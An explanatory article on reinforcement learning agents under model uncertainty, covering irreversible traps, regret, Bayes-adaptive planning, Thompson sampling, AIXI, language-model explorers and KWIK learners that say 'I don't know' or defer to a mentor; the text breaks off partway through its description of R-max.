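# Reinforcement learning agents that act under model uncertainty and defer to others when unsure

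## The learning agent, its ignorance and the problem of irreversible mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent isn't given the rules for how the world responds to its actions, so it has to learn them from what happens. Most learning algorithms do this by trying more or less everything, which is harmless in a board game but could injure a patient in surgery. Since at least the 1990s, some researchers have studied agents that track their own uncertainty and, when acting alone would be dangerous, let a person or a trusted program decide.

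### States, rewards, value and regret

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A rover is on a plateau beside a gully. It can drive around a patch of loose ground, which gives a reward of 0.5 and always leaves it on the plateau, or drive across the patch, which gives a reward of 1 but lands it in the gully one time in ten. It gets no reward in the gully. Suppose for now that it can climb out in one step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, so "always around" and "always across" are both policies.

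To compare them, the agent needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies n steps ahead to γⁿ of its size. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, scales so that it stays between 0 and 1 when the rewards do:

V = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

"Always around" has value 0.5 for any γ. If P is the value of "always across" on the plateau and G is its value in the gully, then P = (1 − γ) + γ(0.9P + 0.1G) and G = γP. This gives P ≈ 0.92 when γ = 0.9 and P ≈ 0.91 when γ = 0.99, so "always across" has a much higher value in both cases.

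If the gully walls are too steep to climb, G = 0. Crossing is then worth 0.53 with γ = 0.9, still a little more than going around, but 0.09 with γ = 0.99. How much an agent loses from an irreversible mistake therefore depends on how much weight it gives to future rewards, and a short-sighted agent will accept such a mistake for a small gain.

Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Over m steps, it is the largest expected total reward that any policy could have collected, minus the expected total reward of the agent's policy. In the gully with an exit, "always across" earns about 909 in 1,000 steps and "always around" earns 500, so "always around" has a regret of about 409, which keeps growing in proportion to time. A rover that goes around for the first 100 steps and always crosses after that has a regret of about 41, which stops growing once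 it starts crossing. Its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step goes to zero. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), counts a class of problems as learnable when some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in it.

### What the agent may not know

Even if the rover knows that the chance of a slide is exactly one in ten, it doesn't know how the next crossing will end. This uncertainty comes from chance within a known model. More driving can't remove it, and the calculation above already includes it.

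Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model of the environment is correct. Suppose the rover starts with equal weight on two models, one with a slide probability of 0.1 and one with 0.5, and then crosses three times without sliding. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first model and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second, so the rover should now put about 85 percent of the weight on the first. These updated weights are its posterior. In general, a model's updated weight is its starting weight times the probability of the observed history under that model, divided by the average of that probability over all the models, weighted by their starting weights.

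The rule works as intended only if the true environment is among the models, an assumption called realizability. Suppose every crossing loosens the ground a little more, which neither of the rover's models allows for. After three safe crossings, the rover is still 85 percent sure of the safer model, and its confidence grows as the ground gets worse. The models' weights always add up to one, so they cannot show that all the models are wrong.

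One remedy is to list many more possible environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, suggest the class of all computable environments, which is extremely broad but computationally intractable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that Bayesian methods need a prior that at least approximately contains the truth and a posterior that a computer can calculate. A short finite list can meet both requirements, but they consider it unrealistic for many real settings.

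If the list is good, experience reduces model uncertainty, which is the purpose of exploring. But the rover may not be able to return from the drive that would resolve the uncertainty.

### The trap

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy. The rover's world is communicating if the rover can climb out of the gully. If the walls are too steep, it becomes a multichain MDP, in which the same policy can end up permanently in different regions, some worse than others. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. Their examples include a slope that an agent can descend but not climb and a risky route that wrecks its components. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that "fatal states", which no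 action can leave, break the common assumption that the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs.

Yu and Heidt give algorithms that find the best long-run policy in multichain MDPs, but the algorithms require the transition graph, which records the states each action can lead to. In the rover's case, this graph would already show that the gully has no exit. The algorithms may also need data from several separate runs. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but an agent with only one run could get permanently stuck while doing so.

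Kosoy uses two tiny environments to illustrate the difficulty. In the first, the agent starts in state s₁. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in s₁. Action b takes it to state s₂, where every action gives a reward of 0 forever. The second environment is the same with a and b swapped. State s₂ is a trap because, once the agent enters it, regret grows linearly whatever the agent does next.

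This is otherwise about as easy as learning gets, since nothing happens by chance, there are only two models, and one of them is true. Yet no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments. Before its first action the agent has seen nothing that differs between them, so it picks a with the same probability p in each. In the first environment it picks b with probability 1 − p and loses all T units of reward that the best policy would collect over T steps, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. In the second it is at least pT. The two add up to at least T, so one of them is at least T/2.

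An agent that does not randomize has regret T in one environment and, at best, 0 in the other. Tossing a coin gives regret T/2 in each, and no agent can guarantee less. Discounting does not help, because for every γ the scaled regret is at least one half in one of the environments. Learning faster does not help either, because the agent already knows which environment it is in after a single step, but cannot use that knowledge to recover if it chose wrongly.

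In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) described two environments in which the agent's first output sends it either to heaven, with credit 1 ever after, or to hell, with credit 0. The environments differ in which output leads to heaven, and Hutter concluded that no single system could do well in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it.

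### How most guarantees avoid it

Many algorithms nevertheless achieve sublinear regret by assuming, in one way or another, that the agent can recover from any mistake.

The simplest way researchers handle irreversible mistakes is to divide time into episodes and reset the agent to its starting state after each one. If each episode in Kosoy's pair lasts 100 steps, the agent loses at most 100 units in the first episode and makes the right choice from the second onward, so its total regret is at most 100 however many episodes follow.

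Some learning guarantees assume that an agent can start over after any mistake. This is true of a video game, but starting over with a spacecraft means buying another one. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. They can do so in a simulator, with only the finished policy deployed, so Kosoy's objection applies where the simulator misses some of the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell expect that sufficiently general agents will always meet situations their training did not contain. The objection is weak for a game but strong for a machine that has to work among people.

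A second way is to assume that the environment itself allows recovery. A communicating MDP is one version. In the more general version in Leike's thesis, the agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the value lost, compared with following the best policy all along, shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. Under this assumption and mild conditions on discounting, Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. This algorithm draws one model from the posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a stretch, and then draws again.

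The assumption is stronger than it looks, because with a constant γ the agent looks ahead a fixed distance, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on. According to the thesis, even environments where every error can eventually be repaired can violate the assumption under such discounting. An agent whose lookahead grows with time avoids this problem. No kind of discounting helps in Kosoy's pair, since the best policy is always worth 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂.

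The third way is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of success. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero, with both measured from the agent's current situation. On Kosoy's pair with equal prior weights, a Thompson sampling agent draws the wrong model half the time and enters the trap. From then on, its value and the best achievable value are both 0, so the trapped agent still meets the definition.

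Plaut and colleagues criticize the definition for this reason. In their 2025 paper, they compare separate runs by the agent and a mentor (a person or trusted policy the agent can consult) from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Leike and colleagues also distinguish the two measures. They prove asymptotic optimality, in the sense that the expected gap goes to zero, without assuming recoverability. They add that assumption for regret and call it unavoidable there.

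### Prior knowledge and outside help

Plaut and colleagues classify all three approaches as assuming that every error is recoverable. The other two branches of their taxonomy cover work in which errors can be catastrophic and the agent has some means of avoiding them.

The first is prior knowledge. Much of this work uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent must maximize reward within safety limits. Some papers assume that the agent knows from the outset exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Others let the agent learn the limits but, as Plaut and colleagues observed in 2024, assume that it starts with a policy that is safe by some margin, observes the safety costs and periodically returns to the start. The transition graph in Yu and Heidt is a less explicit form of prior knowledge.

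Kosoy holds that nobody can solve the trap problem without prior knowledge, but that this is less of a concession than it sounds, because somebody already has the knowledge for any task that a person can do. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the machine, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics.

A badly chosen prior can itself do harm, as the "dogmatic prior" in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* illustrates. This prior can be built around any computable policy, good or bad. Each environment model gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. The twins get nearly all the weight. A Bayesian agent with this prior will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. While it does, each model and its twin predict the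 same observations, so the agent never finds out whether departing from the policy would actually end its rewards.

The remaining option is outside help. Suppose the agent in Kosoy's pair makes one query to a mentor who knows the environment. The mentor takes action a. The agent sees this, rules out the second model and plays a from then on, so its regret is zero. It has learned that b is dangerous without anyone trying it, which it could not have done by trial and error.

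The help can take several forms. Sublinear regret is impossible in general multichain MDPs, so Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the learner request trial runs of a policy it specifies. For a large class of these MDPs, they bound what they call active regret by a multiple of √T, with a number of trial steps that grows only logarithmically in T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that both quantities become linear in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. Kosoy's agent defers, meaning it lets the mentor choose the action, whenever it does not yet know an action to be safe. The agent in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues queries the mentor in states unlike those it has asked about before.

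An agent that defers at every step does as well as its mentor but never becomes self-sufficient, so these theorems bound the number of queries as well as regret. The usual aim is for the number of queries to grow more slowly than T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell stress that the agent also needs some way to tell when to ask. If it uses a posterior for this, realizability matters again. A rover that is 85 percent sure the ground is firm, because none of its models includes loosening ground, may well not ask for help.

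## Acting on a probability distribution over possible environments

After three safe crossings, the rover puts 85 percent of its weight on the model in which the patch is fairly safe. It could now average its two models and take the route that looks better under the average. But another crossing would change the weights, and the rover could choose better afterwards. A Bayes-adaptive agent counts this gain when it compares actions, so it sometimes takes an action mainly to learn from it.

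### From dual control to the Bayes-adaptive MDP

The idea came out of control engineering. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied how to steer a machine whose behaviour the controller doesn't fully know. He named the problem dual control, because each input both steers the machine and tests it. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba had published a related theory of adaptive control in 1959. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, credit both works with the decisive step of making the agent's knowledge part of its state. J. J. Martin developed the idea for Markov chains in a 1967 book, and in his 2002 thesis Michael Duff worked out ways to compute with it under its present name, the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

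The enlarged state, or hyperstate, pairs the physical state s with the agent's posterior. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write the posterior as a table of counts φ. This works when there are finitely many states and actions and the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about unknown probabilities. The count φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a has led from s to s′, plus a starting number that encodes the prior.

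A rover that begins with one imaginary safe crossing and one imaginary slide treats every slide probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After three real safe crossings its counts are 4 and 1, so it predicts a slide with probability 1/5. If it crosses again, it moves to the hyperstate (plateau; 5 and 1) with probability 4/5 and to (gully; 4 and 2) with probability 1/5. In general,

P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σₓ φ(s, a, x)

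where φ′ is φ with 1 added to the count for (s, a, s′). Every other φ′ has probability zero. The value of a hyperstate then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) · V(s′, φ′) ]

Here V is the discounted sum of rewards, without the factor 1 − γ. A policy that attains the maximum in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal. In the enlarged problem, the agent's own predictions replace the unknown probabilities, so a planner could in principle solve it like any other MDP. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies this construction to tasks that a designer writes as logical formulas.

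### Two pulls of an unknown arm

A slot machine has two arms. The known arm pays 0.55 every time. The unknown arm pays 1 with a fixed probability p and otherwise nothing, and the agent's prior over p is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent has two pulls and doesn't discount the second payoff.

The unknown arm has an expected payout of 0.5, so an agent that looks only at the next reward pulls the known arm twice and collects 1.10. Suppose it tries the unknown arm first instead. Half the time the arm pays. The agent's estimate of p then rises to 2/3, which is better than 0.55, so it pulls the same arm again. The other half of the time the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the known arm. This plan is worth

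0.5 + ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

The first pull lowers expected reward by 0.05, but it raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.55 to 0.608, a gain of 0.058. This gain is the value of information, and it exists only because the agent can act differently depending on what it saw. If the known arm's reward were 0.7, the agent would return to that arm whatever it saw, so the information would have no value.

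Information is worth more when there is more time to use it. With three pulls, starting on the unknown arm has an expected total payout of 1.725, compared with 1.65 for staying with the known one. Over a longer horizon, it can be worth pulling an arm that has failed more often than it has paid out. Guez and colleagues give a case with γ = 0.95 in which one arm pays a certain 0.5 and the other has counts of 17 payouts and 19 failures. The second arm's expected payout is 0.472, but the Bayes-optimal agent still pulls it.

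### Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy

A planner can solve the two-pull problem by working backwards from the last pull. This becomes impractical over longer horizons because the number of hyperstates grows exponentially. If every state can lead to every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable hyperstates at a horizon of t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. Ten states and twelve steps give a trillion. Bandits are a rare exception, because John Gittins found a way to score each arm separately such that pulling the highest-scoring arm is Bayes-optimal.

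One response is to estimate the value of information without planning ahead for it. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, ask how much the agent would gain if it learned an action's true value at once. For an action other than the current favourite, the gain is the amount by which its true value x exceeds the favourite's expected value, or zero if it doesn't. For the favourite, it is the amount by which x falls short of the runner-up's expected value. Averaging the gain over the agent's beliefs gives the value of perfect information, VPI, and the agent picks the action with the highest

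E[value] + VPI

To estimate both terms, the agent samples MDPs from its posterior and solves each one. On the slot machine, with each arm valued by its payout per pull, the VPI of the unknown arm is the integral of (x − 0.55) from 0.55 to 1, or about 0.101. Adding this to the arm's expected payout of 0.5 gives 0.601, which is more than the known arm's 0.55, so the agent tries the unknown arm. But one pull doesn't reveal p exactly, so VPI overstates the value of the information it provides. If the known arm paid 0.57, the rule would still choose the unknown arm, even though starting with that arm is worth 1.118 over two pulls and pulling the known arm twice is worth 1.14.

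Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is simpler still. It goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and Malcolm Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, give the version for tasks that come in episodes:

1. Draw one MDP at random from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for that MDP, as if it were the true one.
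3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with everything that happened, and start again.

An unsure agent draws different models in different episodes, so it tries different things. As the posterior narrows, the draws become similar and the agent stops exploring. Keeping one model for a whole episode matters when the reward lies at the end of a long path, since an agent that drew a new model at every step might turn back halfway. Later work has proved bounds on the regret averaged over the prior.

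Posterior sampling, however, does not consider whether information will be useful. On the slot machine, it chooses the unknown arm for the first pull with probability 0.45, the chance that its draw of p exceeds 0.55. It may also explore on the last pull, when there are no later choices for the information to improve. Its expected total reward over the two pulls is about 1.074, which is less than an agent gets by ignoring the unknown arm. The method does well over many episodes, where a few wasted pulls have little effect on the total reward.

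Guez and colleagues approximate the full calculation with a tree of possible futures. Each simulation begins by drawing one MDP from the posterior and then plays out a future in it. Within the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest

Q(h, a) + c · √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )

where Q is the average return that action a has produced after the simulated history h, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried. Beyond the edge of the tree it follows a simple default policy. It then uses the return to update every average along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

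The planner doesn't update its beliefs inside the tree, which would be slow, because draws already reach each branch in the right proportions. In the slot machine example, if the planner draws p as the unknown arm's chance of paying, the simulation has probability p of reaching the branch where that arm pays. High draws therefore reach that branch more often than low ones, and the average p among the draws that reach it is 2/3, as Bayes' rule requires. The planner also draws only the parts of the MDP that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

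In that maze, the algorithm collected a reward of 965, compared with 671 for the next best method that Guez and colleagues ran themselves. It collected 32.7 compared with 21.8 on a 10-by-10 grid, and was barely ahead on an easier task with nine states. Guez and colleagues prove that the search converges to the Bayes-optimal choice, up to a small error that the user sets, but they give no bound on how long this takes. The search can stay wrong for a long time when the best policy is hidden among poor ones.

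Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*, combine tree search with posterior sampling. Their planner generates policies by posterior sampling and builds a tree that branches over whole policies. It follows each policy for K steps before branching again, which cuts the number of branchings over T steps from T to T/K. The plan stays close to Bayes-optimal if the agent's beliefs change slowly enough that it loses little by keeping the same policy for K steps.

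### All computable environments

All of these methods need a list of possible environments. Hutter's paper of 2000, which contains the heaven and hell environments, takes the longest list anyone could hope to use. Its agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler environments count for more. AIXI's hyperstate is the whole history h, and its Bellman equation has the same form as before:

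V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(hae) ]

Here e is what the agent perceives next, including the reward r, and ξ is the weighted average prediction of all programs that fit the history. The sum runs to a fixed horizon. No computer can calculate ξ exactly, so AIXI is an ideal that nobody can run.

AIXI's starting weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, since enough data will override the starting weights. But AIXI's actions affect what data it receives. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable policy, some language gives AIXI a dogmatic prior built around that policy, so AIXI may never try anything else.

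A much milder prior can have the same effect. In the slot machine example, suppose the agent also gives weight w to a model in which the first pull of the unknown arm pays nothing and breaks the machine for good. Trying the arm is now worth (1 − w) · 1.108, which drops below 1.10 once w passes 0.75 percent. The agent then keeps pulling the known arm, which gives it no information about the other one, so w never changes. The threshold is higher when the agent has longer to benefit from a good arm. Over a very long run, an agent that learns p earns 0.651 per pull on average, and only a w above about 16 percent stops it from trying the unknown arm.

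Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this problem. Even with w at 99 percent, the agent draws a model with a working machine once in a hundred times on average, and in 45 percent of those draws the unknown arm looks better. After 154 draws, the chance that it has pulled the arm is more than 50 percent. This is how Thompson sampling can be asymptotically optimal in environments where AIXI may never explore. But if the unknown arm does break the machine, repeated sampling guarantees that the agent will eventually break it.

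### Networks that learn the behaviour from many tasks

A neural network can learn to act much like a Bayes-adaptive agent without being given a posterior. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) names RL² (2016) as the first landmark of this approach. RL² trains a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, on many tasks drawn from a distribution. During a task, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. Across tasks, training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward the network collects in each task, including while it is still finding out what kind of task it is in.

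The training score is therefore the average return over a distribution of environments, for a policy that can use everything it has seen so far. A Bayes-optimal policy with the training distribution as its prior maximizes this score. Suppose the designer trains a network on millions of two-pull slot machines and draws p uniformly for each. The highest possible average return is about 1.108, and a policy can reach it only by trying the unknown arm first, then pulling it again if it pays and switching arms if it doesn't. A network that reaches this score behaves as if it had calculated the estimates of 2/3 and 1/3.

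This argument assumes the best possible network, which training may not reach. A task missing from the training distribution is like an environment with zero prior probability. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the approach up to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent. They warn that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell how much of large models' quick adaptation is genuine learning of this kind.

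### Language models as Bayesian agents

Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways to get language models to explore like Bayesian agents. Arumugam and Griffiths run posterior sampling with unmodified models. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how sure it is, a second writes one plausible hypothesis based on the summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents this design as a template, in which a known algorithm determines how the models work together.

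On a three-digit combination lock and the word game Wordle, the design had lower regret than three other kinds of language agent, though no prompt told any model to explore. Performance depended heavily on the quality of the models. In RiverSwim, where the agent must swim against the current to reach a large reward, regret kept growing linearly with GPT-4o. With o1-mini, it became sublinear and matched that of the classic algorithm, but only on a three-state river, and planning failed again on a longer one. On a five-armed bandit, the model that wrote the hypotheses often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, until Arumugam and Griffiths raised the randomness of its output.

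Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tune a language model so that its probability of generating a candidate, such as a protein sequence, approaches the posterior probability that the candidate is the best one. Generating a candidate then amounts to a step of Thompson sampling. They also prove a regret bound for a variant of Thompson sampling that matches the guarantees of the standard version.

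*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what training rewards. Its Bayes-adaptive method has a model propose several answers to a mathematics problem and treats each as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. Training values each reasoning step by its weighted average value over the hypotheses, and a hypothesis loses weight when its predicted rewards don't match the observed ones. In a toy task, the model had to find which token to repeat three times. With ordinary training, it memorized the two solutions it had seen and failed on a third, while with Bayes-adaptive training it learned to move on to untried sequences.

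The gains on real mathematics were small. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.3 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for GRPO, a common training method that scores each attempt at a problem against other attempts at the same problem. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 58.9 to 59.3 percent but got slightly worse on two of the benchmarks. The reduction in length was larger, with up to 50 percent fewer tokens than GRPO. However, a model receives no rewards while solving a test problem, so it can't perform the update that the theory describes and can only use behavior it learned in training.

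*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to RL². The model gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. Training gives early actions credit for rewards in later attempts, so the model can be rewarded for a failed attempt that reveals something useful. Success rates were 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 points higher on Minesweeper and 19 points higher on a simulated shopping site.

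An agent can also be rewarded directly for gaining information. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) train a model to find a secret number by asking questions, and reward each question by the share of remaining candidates it rules out. The model's uncertainty is narrower than in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, since only the number is unknown and the rules of the game are fixed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 45.3 percent of the games, compared with 14.7 percent when training gave all its questions equal credit for the result of the game. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 43.1 percent without special training. The method requires knowing exactly which candidates remain, which is rarely possible outside a game.

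Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, train a language model to imitate a Bayesian program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The model learns to write out the program's beliefs before each question. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 93 percent of a set of hidden circuits, up from none, and needed 3.4 guesses in a word game, down from 32. Imitating a 70-billion-parameter language model worked less well than imitating the Bayesian program. But when Li and colleagues left one of the three kinds of task out of training, little of the skill carried over to it.

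Information gain differs from the value of information. On the slot machine, the unknown arm is equally informative whether the known arm pays 0.7 or 0.55, but what the agent learns from pulling it can change its later choices only if the known arm pays 0.55. An agent rewarded only for information gain would pull the unknown arm in both cases.

### Gambles on traps and missing models

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward, so it may risk falling into a trap. For the slot machine that may break, with w set to 10 percent, trying the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.9 · 0.651 ≈ 0.586 per pull over a very long run, against 0.55 for leaving it alone. The agent therefore accepts a 10 percent chance of never earning anything again. With only two pulls, it would not try the arm. The far-sighted rover avoided the gully because every crossing carried a new risk. Here the agent takes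 the risk once and can use a good arm forever after, so a longer future favors the gamble. Risk-averse versions of Bayes-adaptive planning give the bad outcome more weight, but they take its probability from the same posterior.

If the prior is right, the agent's choice suits someone who cares only about the average result. If the true chance of breaking is one half, the agent makes the same calculation and the same choice, which is now worth only 0.326 per pull, and it discovers the mistake by breaking the machine. The training used by Jiang and colleagues carries a similar risk, because each attempt starts from the same initial state and mistakes don't carry over. A model can learn from this that bold exploration does little harm, which is true in Minesweeper but false for an agent with a single run.

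The need for realizability is a separate weakness, and it has hurt performance in experiments. Guez and colleagues tested their planner on an infinite grid with either the correct prior or one that swapped the settings for rows and columns, and it earned less with the wrong prior. Arumugam and Griffiths had a language model list the likely causes of a customer's technical problem as a prior for posterior sampling. The list sometimes omitted the true solution, which the algorithm has no way to add. The agent did far better than the other designs when the true solution was on the list, but the researchers had to take it from the dataset's answers to put it there.

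The prior also determines how much an agent values advice. Suppose a mentor knows whether the unknown arm breaks the machine. For the agent with w at 10 percent, the answer is worth 0.055 per pull for the rest of the run, because the agent could try the arm if it is safe and keep earning 0.55 if it isn't. An agent whose prior excludes the possibility of breaking assigns the answer no value, so it would not ask even if asking reduced its reward only slightly.

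## Learners that may answer "I don't know"

The Bayesian rover always makes a prediction. After three safe crossings, it puts the chance of a slide at about 16 percent, the weighted average of its two models' predictions. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a stricter learner that predicts only when its data determine the answer and otherwise says "I don't know". They called the framework KWIK, after the title, and designed it for agents that explore. An agent can also use "I don't know" as a signal to ask a person.

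### The protocol

A KWIK learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each of which assigns an output to every input. For the rover, an input could be a state and an action, and the output the probability of a slide. An opponent picks the true hypothesis from H and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input:

1. The learner either predicts a value or answers "I don't know", written ⊥.
2. If it predicts, the value must lie within ε of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
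3. If it answers ⊥, it sees the true output or a noisy observation of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of ⊥ ("I don't know") answers must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), whatever inputs the opponent picks. Without this bound, a learner could meet the other conditions by always answering ⊥.

Two older models of learning fit reinforcement learning agents badly. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of examples with the answers given, then predicts on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. But an agent's inputs depend on where it goes, which changes as it learns. In the mistake-bound model, an opponent picks the inputs, and the learner must predict every time. It sees the right answer after each mistake, and the theorems limit the total number of mistakes. But an agent that wrongly predicts that a route is bad won't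 take it, so it may never be corrected. KWIK lets an opponent pick the inputs, as in the mistake-bound model, but bans mistakes, as PAC does after training.

### A route that regression never finds

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate the difference with an agent that repeatedly travels through a small road network. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are (1, 2, 0), but the agent doesn't know them. Each of the three paths includes four roads with features [1,1,1], so each of those roads has a cost of 3.

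| Path | Other roads | True cost | Cost with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0,0,1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper first gives the bottom path's cost as 15, but its own derivation gives 14.)

The agent tries the middle path first because it has the fewest roads. It finds that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit these observations perfectly, so ordinary regression may well choose them. The middle path then appears to have the lowest cost, so the agent keeps taking it indefinitely. It observes nothing new, and each trip costs one unit more than necessary.

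A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine, even when the data don't determine every weight. Since [0,1,1] is [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], a road with features [0,1,1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom path costs 14. But no combination of the observed roads gives [0,0,1], so the learner answers ⊥ ("I don't know") for the top path. The agent provisionally assumes that the roads with unknown costs are free, takes the top path and finds that they are. It can now calculate all three weights. Whenever the agent takes a path that isn't the cheapest, it observes a cost that the earlier data didn't determine. With d features, this can happen at most d times.

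### How many times the learner must abstain

If H is finite and there is no noise, a simple enumeration algorithm works. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all agree on the next input, it gives their common prediction. If they disagree, it answers ⊥, sees the correct output and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

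In the paper's example, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner tries to predict whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner has to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorized the result for each group of patrons might have to do so 1,024 times.

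Noise raises the number, because one observation no longer rules anything out. To estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, a KWIK learner abstains until it has seen

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

tosses. If the rover wants its slide probability to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, it needs 185 crossings. To get within 0.05, it needs 738. The Bayesian rover was 85 percent sure after three crossings only because it considered two possible values, whereas the coin learner allows for every value between 0 and 1.

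Some problems are easy to learn if the learner may make mistakes and hopeless if it may not. Suppose a lock has n switches and opens when certain switches are in certain positions. A mistake-bound learner predicts "closed" until the lock opens. It then assumes that every switch must stay where it was, and with each later mistake it identifies at least one switch that doesn't matter. It makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

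A KWIK learner can't use "closed" as a default, because that guess might be wrong. It also learns very little from each failed setting, so the number of times it may have to abstain grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives a more extreme case, in which exactly one setting works. A learner that guesses "closed" by default makes one mistake, but with 20 switches a KWIK learner may abstain 1,048,575 times.

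### Treating the unknown as attractive

Some exploration algorithms already separated the known from the unknown before KWIK gave this step a name. One is R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*. It works as follows in an MDP:

1. Treat every action in every state as unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown action pays the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state that pays Rmax forever.
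2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps under this model and follow it.
3. Record the results. After enough tries of an action in a state, treat it as known, put the observed frequencies into the model and plan again.

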